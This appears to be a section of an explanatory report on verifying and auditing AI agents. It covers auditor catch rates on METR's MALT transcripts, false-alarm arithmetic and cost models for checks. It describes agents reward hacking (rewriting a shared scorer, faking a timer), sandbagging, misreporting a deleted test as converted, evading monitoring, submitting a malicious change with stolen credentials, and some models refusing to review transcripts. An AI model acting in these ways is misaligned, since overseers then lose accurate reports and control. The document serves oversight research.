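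Sun and colleagues reran selected cases with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra. It avoided the false pass on the document ranking by declining to say whether the ranking was correct. But it still accepted the recovered database and rejected the video program. More capable models may therefore fix some of these errors, but a team would do better to tell the verifier which records the agent can write to.

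### Checking while the agent works

The agent can also submit claims to the verifier while it works on a task. When the verifier refutes a claim, it returns a counterexample. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna tasks from three benchmarks, once with the verifier and once without. The benchmarks included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and CyberGym, in which the agent must find an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

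| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Across all three, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and nine only without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On one mathematics problem, the agent's wrong answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by analysis, and the agent corrected it.

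The checks may not account for all of the improvement, because the agent with the verifier also had much more computing power available. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the software sent it back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate, and being told to keep going might have helped by itself. The CyberGym result is easier to attribute to the checks, since the agent had two hours per task with or without the verifier and nothing stopped it from finishing early.

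The verifier made runs take roughly ten times as long. To check finished work, it needed tens of minutes per attempt, while an agent could produce an attempt in about three minutes. The transcript method took seconds per comparison. The verifier's delay may be acceptable for a security fix or a mathematical result, but not for a $40 refund, where one query to the provider answers the main question.

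### A solution the benchmark had accepted

The verifier also refuted a solution that had received full marks. The task was to find the dominant eigenvalue λ of a matrix A, and its eigenvector v, faster than a standard library does. Multiplying an eigenvector by A only stretches or shrinks it, so Av = λv, and the answer had to pass a numerical test of that equation.

For a 2 × 2 matrix with top row (a, b), the solution calculated the eigenvector as (b, λ − a). This is correct in exact arithmetic. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one in which a is about −5.44 × 10²³. At that size, the numbers that the computer can store are about 67 million apart, so the small difference between λ and a disappears. The solution then gives v = (−1, 0), and

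Av = (5.44 × 10²³, 0.53), but λv = (5.44 × 10²³, 0)

The second entries differ, so the answer fails the test stated in the task. A different formula and the standard library both handle the same matrix correctly.

The benchmark had missed this because its correctness tests used only one fixed random matrix of each size. Its speed test generated many more but never checked the answers.

Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking. The label isn't unreasonable, because the agent delivered the code even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. But the code works on ordinary matrices, and the agent may have judged the failure unimportant. The refutation is solid either way, because anyone can run the code on that matrix. Yet a study that treats the benchmark's grades as the truth would count the refutation as a mistake by the verifier.

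### Judges that open the files

Sending an agent to inspect another agent's work is an older idea. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three agent systems attempt 55 software development tasks with a total of 365 requirements. For each requirement, a judge agent found and read the relevant files, then decided whether the work met it. Three experts had separately judged all of the work and then debated until they reached a consensus.

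The judge agreed with that consensus on 84% to 92% of requirements, depending on the agent system and whether the judge also had records of the agent's steps. An ordinary language-model judge agreed on 60% to 84%. The individual experts averaged 85% to 89% before their discussion. In one test, a judge that only answered the question agreed 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% with a map of the project, 82% when the judge could read files, and 90% when it could find the right ones.

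Unlike the 2026 verifier, this judge didn't have one model audit another's checks or use fixed rules to compute the verdict. The experts' consensus was only their best opinion. Most requirements in these tests were unmet, so a judge could score fairly well by usually rejecting them.

The system has not performed well in later tests. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared it with three others, including their own verifier, Gandalf. They used 2,464 criteria that bankers had judged for investment-banking tasks, and 396 for personal tasks such as scheduling.

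| Verifier | What it inspects | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools in the agent's own environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | Transcript, including tool results | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through its own set of tools | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Agent-as-a-Judge could open the files but made many more mistakes than a verifier that only read the transcript. It follows a fixed sequence of steps, while Gandalf chooses what to open for each criterion. Agent-as-a-Judge was also built for code, not spreadsheets and calendars. A verifier with access to the state can still fail if it looks in the wrong place or misreads what it finds.

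The transcript reader did well because its transcripts included the tool results. In Sanayei and colleagues' main test, AutoRubric received only the agent's final response and scored an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf and 0.96 for their own verifier. The tasks and models were different, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the results fit the idea that tool outputs make a transcript useful and the agent's prose adds much less. (Each team's own verifier came first in its own tests.)

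### Checking claims against screenshots

When an agent works on websites, a monitor often has no database to query. Rosset and colleagues therefore check the agent's claims against screenshots taken during the run. Their verifier writes criteria from the task, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the run once from the agent's text alone and again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. If the two scores differ, the agent may have made something up.

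The verifier looks for three kinds of unsupported claim. In a contradiction, the screenshots conflict with what the agent reported. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. In a fabrication, the agent states something that appears nowhere, such as a price. In an omission, the agent doesn't check everything it needs to, such as when it names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions.

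Rosset and colleagues measured the verifier's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether the agent had achieved the user's goal was 0.64 on 140 runs labelled in-house and 0.58 on 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. The verifier accepted 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, but rejected about a third of the successful runs in both. A typical run took about 65 model calls.

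Kappa between the verifier and the outside annotators was only 0.39 when measured with the labels they gave before seeing its verdict and reasons, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful. With the labels they gave afterward, kappa was 0.58. The paper uses this second figure to conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, since kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57.

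Annotators changed 34 of their judgments on outcomes, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had accepted a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded normal, then rechecked the screenshots and found no evidence for any of them. But a fluent explanation can also persuade a person to accept a wrong verdict, just as an agent's explanation can sway a model. The labels given beforehand are therefore the fairer test of agreement, although they probably miss some failures.

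A screenshot can also miss the final state, since an edited document looks the same on screen whether or not the agent saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for phones and computers that can read files and databases as well as the screen. The verifier treats the agent's completion message as a reason to look further, but never marks a requirement as met on that message alone. It abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

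On a set of Android tasks, VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read stored data. It wrongly accepted three failed runs in each setting. In one case, a user had asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. A judge that looked at the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did an automatically written script, but VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media storage.

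Across three test environments, it rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. It also abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and a company would still have to decide how to handle those runs.

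## Finding misbehaviour in large numbers of transcripts

Suppose the shop has kept the transcripts of 100,000 customer conversations and wants to know how often its agents misbehaved. It could use an AI auditor, a model that reads stored transcripts and scores each one for signs of misbehaviour. The auditor can't block anything because the conversations are over, but it can work more slowly than a live monitor and look for problems that nobody had thought of when the agents were running.

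But an auditor often has less to check against. By the time it reads a transcript, the order may have changed several times and the agent's sandbox may be gone. The transcript still contains the payment provider's replies, but they are mixed with the agent's remarks about them. The auditor has to identify the lines that came from software and use them to check the lines the agent wrote.

### Labelling 10,919 transcripts

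To measure how well auditors find misbehaviour, researchers need transcripts in which they already know what the agent did. METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of transcripts in which 21 models work on 403 software and research tasks.

| Group | Transcripts | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | A person reviewed the transcript |
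| Presumed benign | 8,229 | METR had neither prompted nor detected misbehaviour |
| Prompted | 1,505 | METR told the model to misbehave, and a person reviewed the result |
| Unprompted | 171 | METR found suspicious behaviour, and a person confirmed it |

Most of the unprompted cases are reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. METR labelled 103 such cases. In one, an agent had to make a model-training script run faster. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.

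METR found these cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using some automated classification. These methods tend to find misbehaviour that leaves an obvious trace. METR expects about 6% of the labels in the presumed benign group to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, nearly three times as many as in the whole unprompted group. Some of them may involve only minor misbehaviour, and METR tested its auditors only on the reviewed transcripts. But the estimate suggests that a keyword search is a poor way to find every case.

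The other main category is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR looked for natural examples and found none of the severe kinds, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext or give up early, without being caught. These instructions often appeared in the model's reasoning and would have revealed the sandbagging, so a second model edited the reasoning, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

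### Newer auditors on the same data

METR's auditors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk as a reminder of the task. They gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. METR set the threshold to flag 5% of benign transcripts, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could review during an evaluation.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed METR's prompt as little as possible. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the transcripts.

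| Caught by the best auditors at a 5% false-positive rate | METR | Hall and Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

The improvement on reward hacking doesn't seem to come only from newer models. The news site OpenTools reports in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* that GPT-5 had a 98% catch rate in the new test, and GPT-5 was also METR's best auditor. With so few examples of reward hacking, a slightly different selection of transcripts could change the result by several points.

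All the auditors caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. The agent noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function to pass everything. It wrote in its reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct".

In METR's original test, the auditor, o4-mini, missed an equally blatant case. An agent told to make a piece of code run faster instead replaced the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. It labelled the change a "performance trick" in a comment. Although this code was in the transcript, the auditor scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the code "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers" or exploiting the environment. A second clock outside the agent's reach would have exposed the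 trick without anyone having to read the code.

METR's auditors also missed several obvious cases of reward hacking during an evaluation of GPT-5, and METR found them later by other means. METR expects better prompts and stronger models to fix many of these failures, and the new results on reward hacking are consistent with that.

### Why the 80% is less reassuring

The sandbagging result is much weaker evidence about real agents, because nearly all the examples came from a model that METR had told to sandbag, and the model's reasoning often stated the plan. When METR hid the reasoning from its auditors, they became worse at catching sandbagging but did about as well on reward hacking, though the reward-hacking comparison is rough because few of those transcripts had visible reasoning. Reward hacking usually has to appear in the agent's code, whereas sandbagging may produce nothing except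 a mediocre answer.

METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or a mixture of languages. This hardly affected the auditors' results. But even the vague versions could mention sabotage, so the test provides little evidence about how auditors would do with an agent that never writes its intention down.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging, even though it could test their behaviour, study their internal workings and train them further. An auditor who has only stored transcripts can't use any of these methods.

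Comparing transcripts may help. A single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, but a model that solves hard problems and repeatedly fails easier ones of the same kind deserves a closer look. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges that read one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several. At the shop, each of fifty $40 refunds might look reasonable until a reviewer notices that they all went to the same card. However, simply giving an agent the whole collection to search doesn't scale well.

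### 4,900 false alarms

Even an auditor that catches nearly every bad transcript can create a lot of work. Suppose that 2% of the shop's 100,000 transcripts are bad, and that the auditor catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Good | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,860 | 93,140 | 100,000 |

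Only 29% of the flagged transcripts contain misbehaviour. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged transcript, reviewing all 6,860 would take about 1,140 hours, or more than half a working year. That is far less than the 16,700 hours needed to check every transcript, but few organisations would pay for it.

With the catch rate unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 2% for half of the alarms to be real, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten to be real. A 5% rate is workable for an evaluation with a few thousand runs but unworkable for a company like OpenAI, whose internal monitor covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months. At that rate, even ten million transcripts would produce roughly half a million false alarms.

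A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer real cases. METR also found that its auditors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If an auditor gives most of its false alarms a 10, no threshold can remove them without also removing the real cases that scored 10. METR thought there was a lot of room for improvement at very low false-positive rates.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible option when it is essential to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but they think the same auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

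### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

An estimate doesn't require anyone to know which alarms are false, only how many there are likely to be. Let b be the true share of bad transcripts, c the catch rate, f the false-positive rate and s the share that the auditor flags. Then

s = c × b + f × (1 − b)

and solving for b gives

b = (s − f) / (c − f)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.86% of the transcripts, so

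b = (0.0686 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.02

which is the correct 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

The estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate, f, because most of the flags in this example are false. If f were 4%, the estimate would be 3.0%, and if it were 6%, 0.9%. A 5% rate measured on about 1,000 benign transcripts, roughly the number that METR reviewed, is compatible with a true rate from about 3.8% to 6.5%, which puts the estimate of misbehaviour anywhere from 3.2% down to 0.4%. The catch rate matters much less, since lowering it from 98% to 87% would raise the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

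Error rates from MALT might also be wrong for the shop, whose transcripts contain complaints about damaged parcels instead of code. It would be better for people to check a random sample of the shop's own flags. If they checked 300 of the 6,860 and found 86 real cases, the full set would probably contain between 1,600 and 2,300. Checking the sample would take about 50 hours, compared with 1,140 for all the flags.

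Such a sample doesn't show how many bad transcripts the auditor missed. People could also check 300 unflagged transcripts, but even if they found no bad ones, there could still be around 900 among the 93,140. The shop would probably have to estimate the miss rate by planting known bad cases.

Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. If the auditor flagged 6.86% of transcripts in July and 7.79% in August, and its error rates stayed the same, misbehaviour rose by

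(0.0779 − 0.0686) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01

or one percentage point. The false-positive rate mostly cancels out. It won't if the shop switches to a new agent in August whose style of writing sets off more false alarms.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), at the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions of real coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted one that it couldn't convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick.

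The forum version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* explains how the AI judge worked. Claude Fable drafted the criteria, and the researchers revised them by hand after trying them on 100 random sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then did a sceptical second review of every case the judge had rated severe.

At rates this low, a second reader is essential, because a judge with a 2% false-positive rate could flag 2% of sessions even if none contained misbehaviour. But the second reader saw only the severe flags, so, like the second stage of Anthropic's permission classifier, it could remove cases but not add them. If the second reader was accurate, the true rates are more likely to be above 2% than below.

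### The $400,000 investigation

The METR and Redwood investigators who studied the attack on Hugging Face wanted to know what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 working years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues gave the job to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. The researchers estimate that this used around $400,000 of free API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, then to 400 million.

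The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself a lot to read. The reports were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but a message or a piece of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, so they had to rely on the agents for much of the work.

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect they missed other errors, and they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

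GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

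An agent's explanations can sway a reviewer, and the same thing happened here on a much larger scale. Other agents had given the approval, but none of them had the authority to. The second analysis agent didn't correct the first one's bias. Both were GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that their analysis agents had lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

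It helped when the team could check its analysis against other evidence. For example, the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed approximate ones and compared them with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The team had no similar way to check its general impressions of the agents' motives, so the parts of the report that depend on those impressions deserve more caution than the counts.

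Wijk and colleagues nevertheless say that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. That seems right, since there was so much to read that the realistic alternative was to read a small sample and guess about the rest.

### Rules that choose what to read

One way to reduce the load is to have the auditing model skip routine actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) does this by first checking actions against fixed rules. Some rules flag a single action, such as a shell command that matches a certain pattern. Others flag a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. The model examines an action, together with the steps that led up to it, only after a rule is triggered.

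They designed this to stop live agents, but tested it on recorded runs, and the same rules could select passages from stored transcripts.

A language model writes the rules. It looks at harmful runs that the system missed and harmless ones that it flagged, then proposes changes to both the rules and the auditor's instructions. The system keeps a change only if it improves

catch rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

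so an improvement in accuracy can justify some extra cost. The final test used 149 workplace runs, 81 of them harmful, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor.

| | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

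The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens, caught seven fewer harmful runs and raised half as many false alarms. At these rates, it would catch about 170 fewer harmful runs in the shop's 100,000 transcripts and raise about 5,800 fewer false alarms, a trade-off many companies would accept.

But half as many false alarms here means four instead of eight, out of 68 harmless runs. The tuned system flagged 24.2% of a separate set of 33 harmless runs that the researchers used to validate it, so its true false-positive rate could be much higher than 5.9%. The researchers also kept only runs on which a check of the final state and a model judge agreed about whether harm had occurred, so the test left out many of the ambiguous cases that make auditing difficult.

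Auditing every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, no rule had fired on the relevant action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded by the button's number instead of its label, so a rule had nothing to match. Another was a software upgrade. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules would help only with the first five, and the log would also have to record more about the clicks.

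### Reading once and keeping notes

Screening rules work best when a company knows what it is looking for. The company may also need to check old transcripts against new rules, and rereading all of them for each new rule is expensive.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads each transcript once and writes a factual account of it, called a ledger. The better of the paper's two ledger versions describes every action in chronological order, with its recipients, amounts and results, in about 1,100 tokens. The model writes the ledger without access to the rules that will be checked later, and it must not make any judgments. A second model then checks each new rule against the ledger alone.

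On the longest transcripts they tested, one check by rereading costs about 30,100 tokens. Writing a ledger costs about 31,900, and each check of it costs about 2,100. For k rules, the totals are

rereading = 30,100 × k

ledger = 31,900 + 2,100 × k

Rereading the transcripts uses slightly fewer tokens than the ledger for a single check, but the ledger uses fewer for two or more. For eight rules, rereading uses about 240,000 tokens and the ledger about 49,000, roughly a fifth as many. With shorter transcripts, the saving was closer to half.

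Across 900 transcripts, the ledger reader was significantly more accurate than the same model rereading the full transcripts on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the others. One set needed several facts at once, such as whether an agent had emailed someone the user never mentioned. On these rules, the ledger reader scored 0.777, compared with 0.706 for the same model rereading the transcripts and 0.713 for a larger one. (The measure is AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5.)

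One of the paper's tests may explain why a summary works better than the original. When the rereading model had to list the relevant actions first, its score rose to 0.772, almost level with the ledger reader's 0.780 in that test. The ledger's accuracy advantage may come largely from making a model go through the actions before it gives a verdict, but its cost advantage doesn't depend on this.

Ledgers fail when the evidence is in something the writer left out. They did badly on long outputs from agents that operate a computer, on rules about the content of messages, and on cases where the writer hadn't recorded who took each action. The larger model was also better at some rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts. A program that extracted the tool calls did better than the ledger on some rules about a single action.

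A ledger is also another account written by a model. Hu's experiments showed how easily a summary can lose the word "unverified", and a ledger could similarly record an agent's false claim of a refund as an actual refund. The reader can't discover this because it never sees the payment provider's reply. The shop should therefore keep the original transcripts and check them before acting on a verdict based on a ledger. If a new rule concerns refunds over $100, the shop can query the payment provider and doesn't need ledgers.

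### Checking after every step

An auditor that gives a verdict after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a good run of 20 steps is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, offer a statistical method that limits false alarms over the whole run, however long it lasts. It works with any monitor that scores each step, and treats the scores as evidence about whether the run will end in a correct answer. After step t, it calculates

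M_t = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

and raises an alarm if M_t ever passes a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low score appears at 40% of the steps in failing runs and 10% of those in successful runs, independently of the other steps. One low score gives M = 4, two give 16 and three give 64. A high score multiplies M by 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, so M can fall again after one bad step. If these probabilities were exactly right, a threshold of 20 would give a successful run at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being flagged.

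Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the method estimates them from past runs with known results. It then takes a separate group of successful runs, records the highest value M reached in each, and sets the threshold high enough that few successful runs would ever cross it. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest value, checking after every step doesn't add false alarms.

The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is no more than α. The number of successful runs needed to set the threshold is at least

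n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

This is 59 runs with both values at 5% and about 1,060 with both at 0.5%, so a low false-alarm rate requires many labelled runs.

Across six datasets and three agents, Sadhuka and colleagues found that the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives they tried. It can also save money by stopping runs that are likely to fail. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

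The method's guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The number of bad runs the method catches still depends on the scores it receives. Even with a limit of 5% per run, the shop could still get 4,900 false alarms from its 98,000 good transcripts, and it would need a much lower limit to avoid them.

It also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. An agent that learned what the monitor scores highly would break that assumption, and an ordinary change of model might too. The shop would have to label a new set of runs whenever it replaced its agent.

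## Dividing the checking among code, AI reviewers and people

The shop could have a script, an AI reviewer and a person check every refund, but it would pay for all three, and they might catch the same mistakes. It can use four questions to decide which checks an action needs.

1. Can anyone test the claim against something the agent did not produce? If so, start with code that makes the comparison. If not, start with a text review.
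2. How much does a miss cost? The more it costs, the more a second check is worth.
3. Can the shop undo the action? If it can, the check can run afterwards. If it can't, the check has to finish before the action goes ahead, and a person should approve the expensive ones.
4. How much does the check overlap with the others? Add it only if it catches enough errors that they miss.

For order 1187, a script would query the payment provider after the refund, and a model would compare the refund with the policy. A mistake costs $40, so nobody needs to approve the refund in advance. A person should make the final decision on a $4,000 refund to a new bank account, because the shop may never get the money back. Code can still check the order and the delivery date before the payment.

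Evidence supports parts of the rule, but the rule as a whole rests on reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar order: fixed rules for exact policy violations, then a model with written criteria for cases that need context, and an investigating agent only when the sequence of events or a changing state requires one.

Models can misjudge which rules code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested them on 832 conditions taken from regulations, agents' rules and other sources. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but much less on regulations. GPT-4o sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge, while Llama-3.1-70B assigned 37% of the judgment calls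 to code.

On the rules of a working credit agent, all four models favored code, and they wrongly assigned it 29% to 71% of the rules that needed judgment. A newer reasoning model did even worse, at 92%. Giving code these rules is the more dangerous mistake, because the code then approves things that nobody has judged. For example, one rule prohibited the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Code can read that field, but the agent writes it, so its value doesn't prove that the customer consented. Only 24 of the credit agent's rules needed judgment, so the percentages are rough, but a shop with a few dozen refund rules should have a person sort them once, in advance.

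### What a check costs

The expected cost of a monitor is

running cost + (harmful actions missed × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of handling one)

In this invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. Each miss costs $500 and each false alarm costs $5. A state check catches 70% of the harmful actions, wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones and costs $10 to run. A text review catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% and costs $200. A team that uses both investigates anything that either one flags.

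| | Running cost | Missed harm | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| State check | $10 | $15,000 | $50 | $15,060 |
| Text review | $200 | $10,000 | $2,475 | $12,675 |
| Both, with independent misses | $210 | $3,000 | $2,520 | $5,730 |
| Both, but the state check catches only what the text review does | $210 | $10,000 | $2,520 | $12,730 |

The last two rows use the same checks with the same error rates, and the $7,000 difference comes entirely from how much the harmful actions caught by each check overlap. In the last row, the state check adds about $55 and catches nothing new, but it would pay for itself by catching a single harmful action that the text review missed. Adding the text review to the state check costs about $2,670, nearly all of it for false alarms, so the text review would have to catch at least six of the 30 harmful actions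 that the state check missed to pay for itself.

Investigating only the actions that both checks flag would nearly eliminate false alarms. But if the two checks' misses are independent, this would let 44 harmful actions through, at a total cost of about $22,200, which is worse than using either check alone.

The best choice can depend on what a false alarm costs and how many actions are harmful. If a false alarm cost $10 instead of $5, using the state check alone would cost about the same as using the text review alone. If only ten of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the state check alone would be cheapest, at about $1,560, compared with $3,060 for both checks if their misses were independent. The formula leaves out the work of handling correct alarms, which at $5 each would add less than $500 to any row. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to convert percentages into the number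 of cases that people will receive. Here, the two checks together would produce about 600 cases.

Real checks can cost more than these. In tests by Sanayei and colleagues, a verifier that inspected both the state and the transcript cost about 12 cents per criterion, compared with about 3 cents for one that read only the agent's final response. At 12 cents each, 10,000 checks would cost $1,200, which is less than the cost of three misses at $500 each.

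Adding more of the same check tends to help less. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents with one AI critic solved 62.7% of command-line tasks at $0.47 per attempt. With four critics they solved 65.8% at $0.62, a gain of about three percentage points for about a third more money. A second round of criticism raised one model's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

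The calculation is different when agents pass work along a chain, because a check early in the chain changes how many errors arrive later. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models this. Each agent checks the work it receives, which removes a share r of the inherited errors, and then makes a new error with probability g. In a long chain, the share of bad work settles at

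g / (g + r − g × r)

If g is 5%, a check that removes 70% of inherited errors leaves 7.0% of the work bad, and one that removes 90% leaves 5.5%. A perfect check would still leave 5%, because it can't remove errors the agent makes afterwards. In such a chain, a check on the finished work may be worth more than better checks between the steps.

### What people catch when they approve single actions

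A person is usually the slowest and most expensive check, so it matters what people catch that software misses. The most direct evidence is the August 2026 study by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the company's classifier stopped 89%. The testers, unlike the classifier, got worse as they saw more prompts.

In the same study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. If both had checked every command, the catch rate would have risen from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of six.

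Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The commands were also plainly dangerous, and some harmful actions are less obvious. The same classifier had missed 17% of real overeager actions in an earlier test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

If we apply the study's numbers to the invented example, having a person approve every action appears to cost more than it saves. If a person spends ten seconds on each of the 10,000 actions and earns $36 an hour, approval costs $1,000. Six harmful actions remain after both automatic checks, and a person who catches 13.6% of them saves about $410.

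Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions, described in terms they understand, than to a stream of commands. It could also be that more plans deserve rejection, or that users wanted something different, and nobody has measured how many dangerous plans they catch. Still, users know their own intentions better than any classifier does, and reviewing a plan gives them a good opportunity to check that the proposed work matches those intentions.

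Permission prompts also give people little information for deciding what to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

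Developers who review code carefully also don't always review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Many developers said they would give agents more freedom if there were limits on what agents can do and if they could see and reverse what agents were doing.

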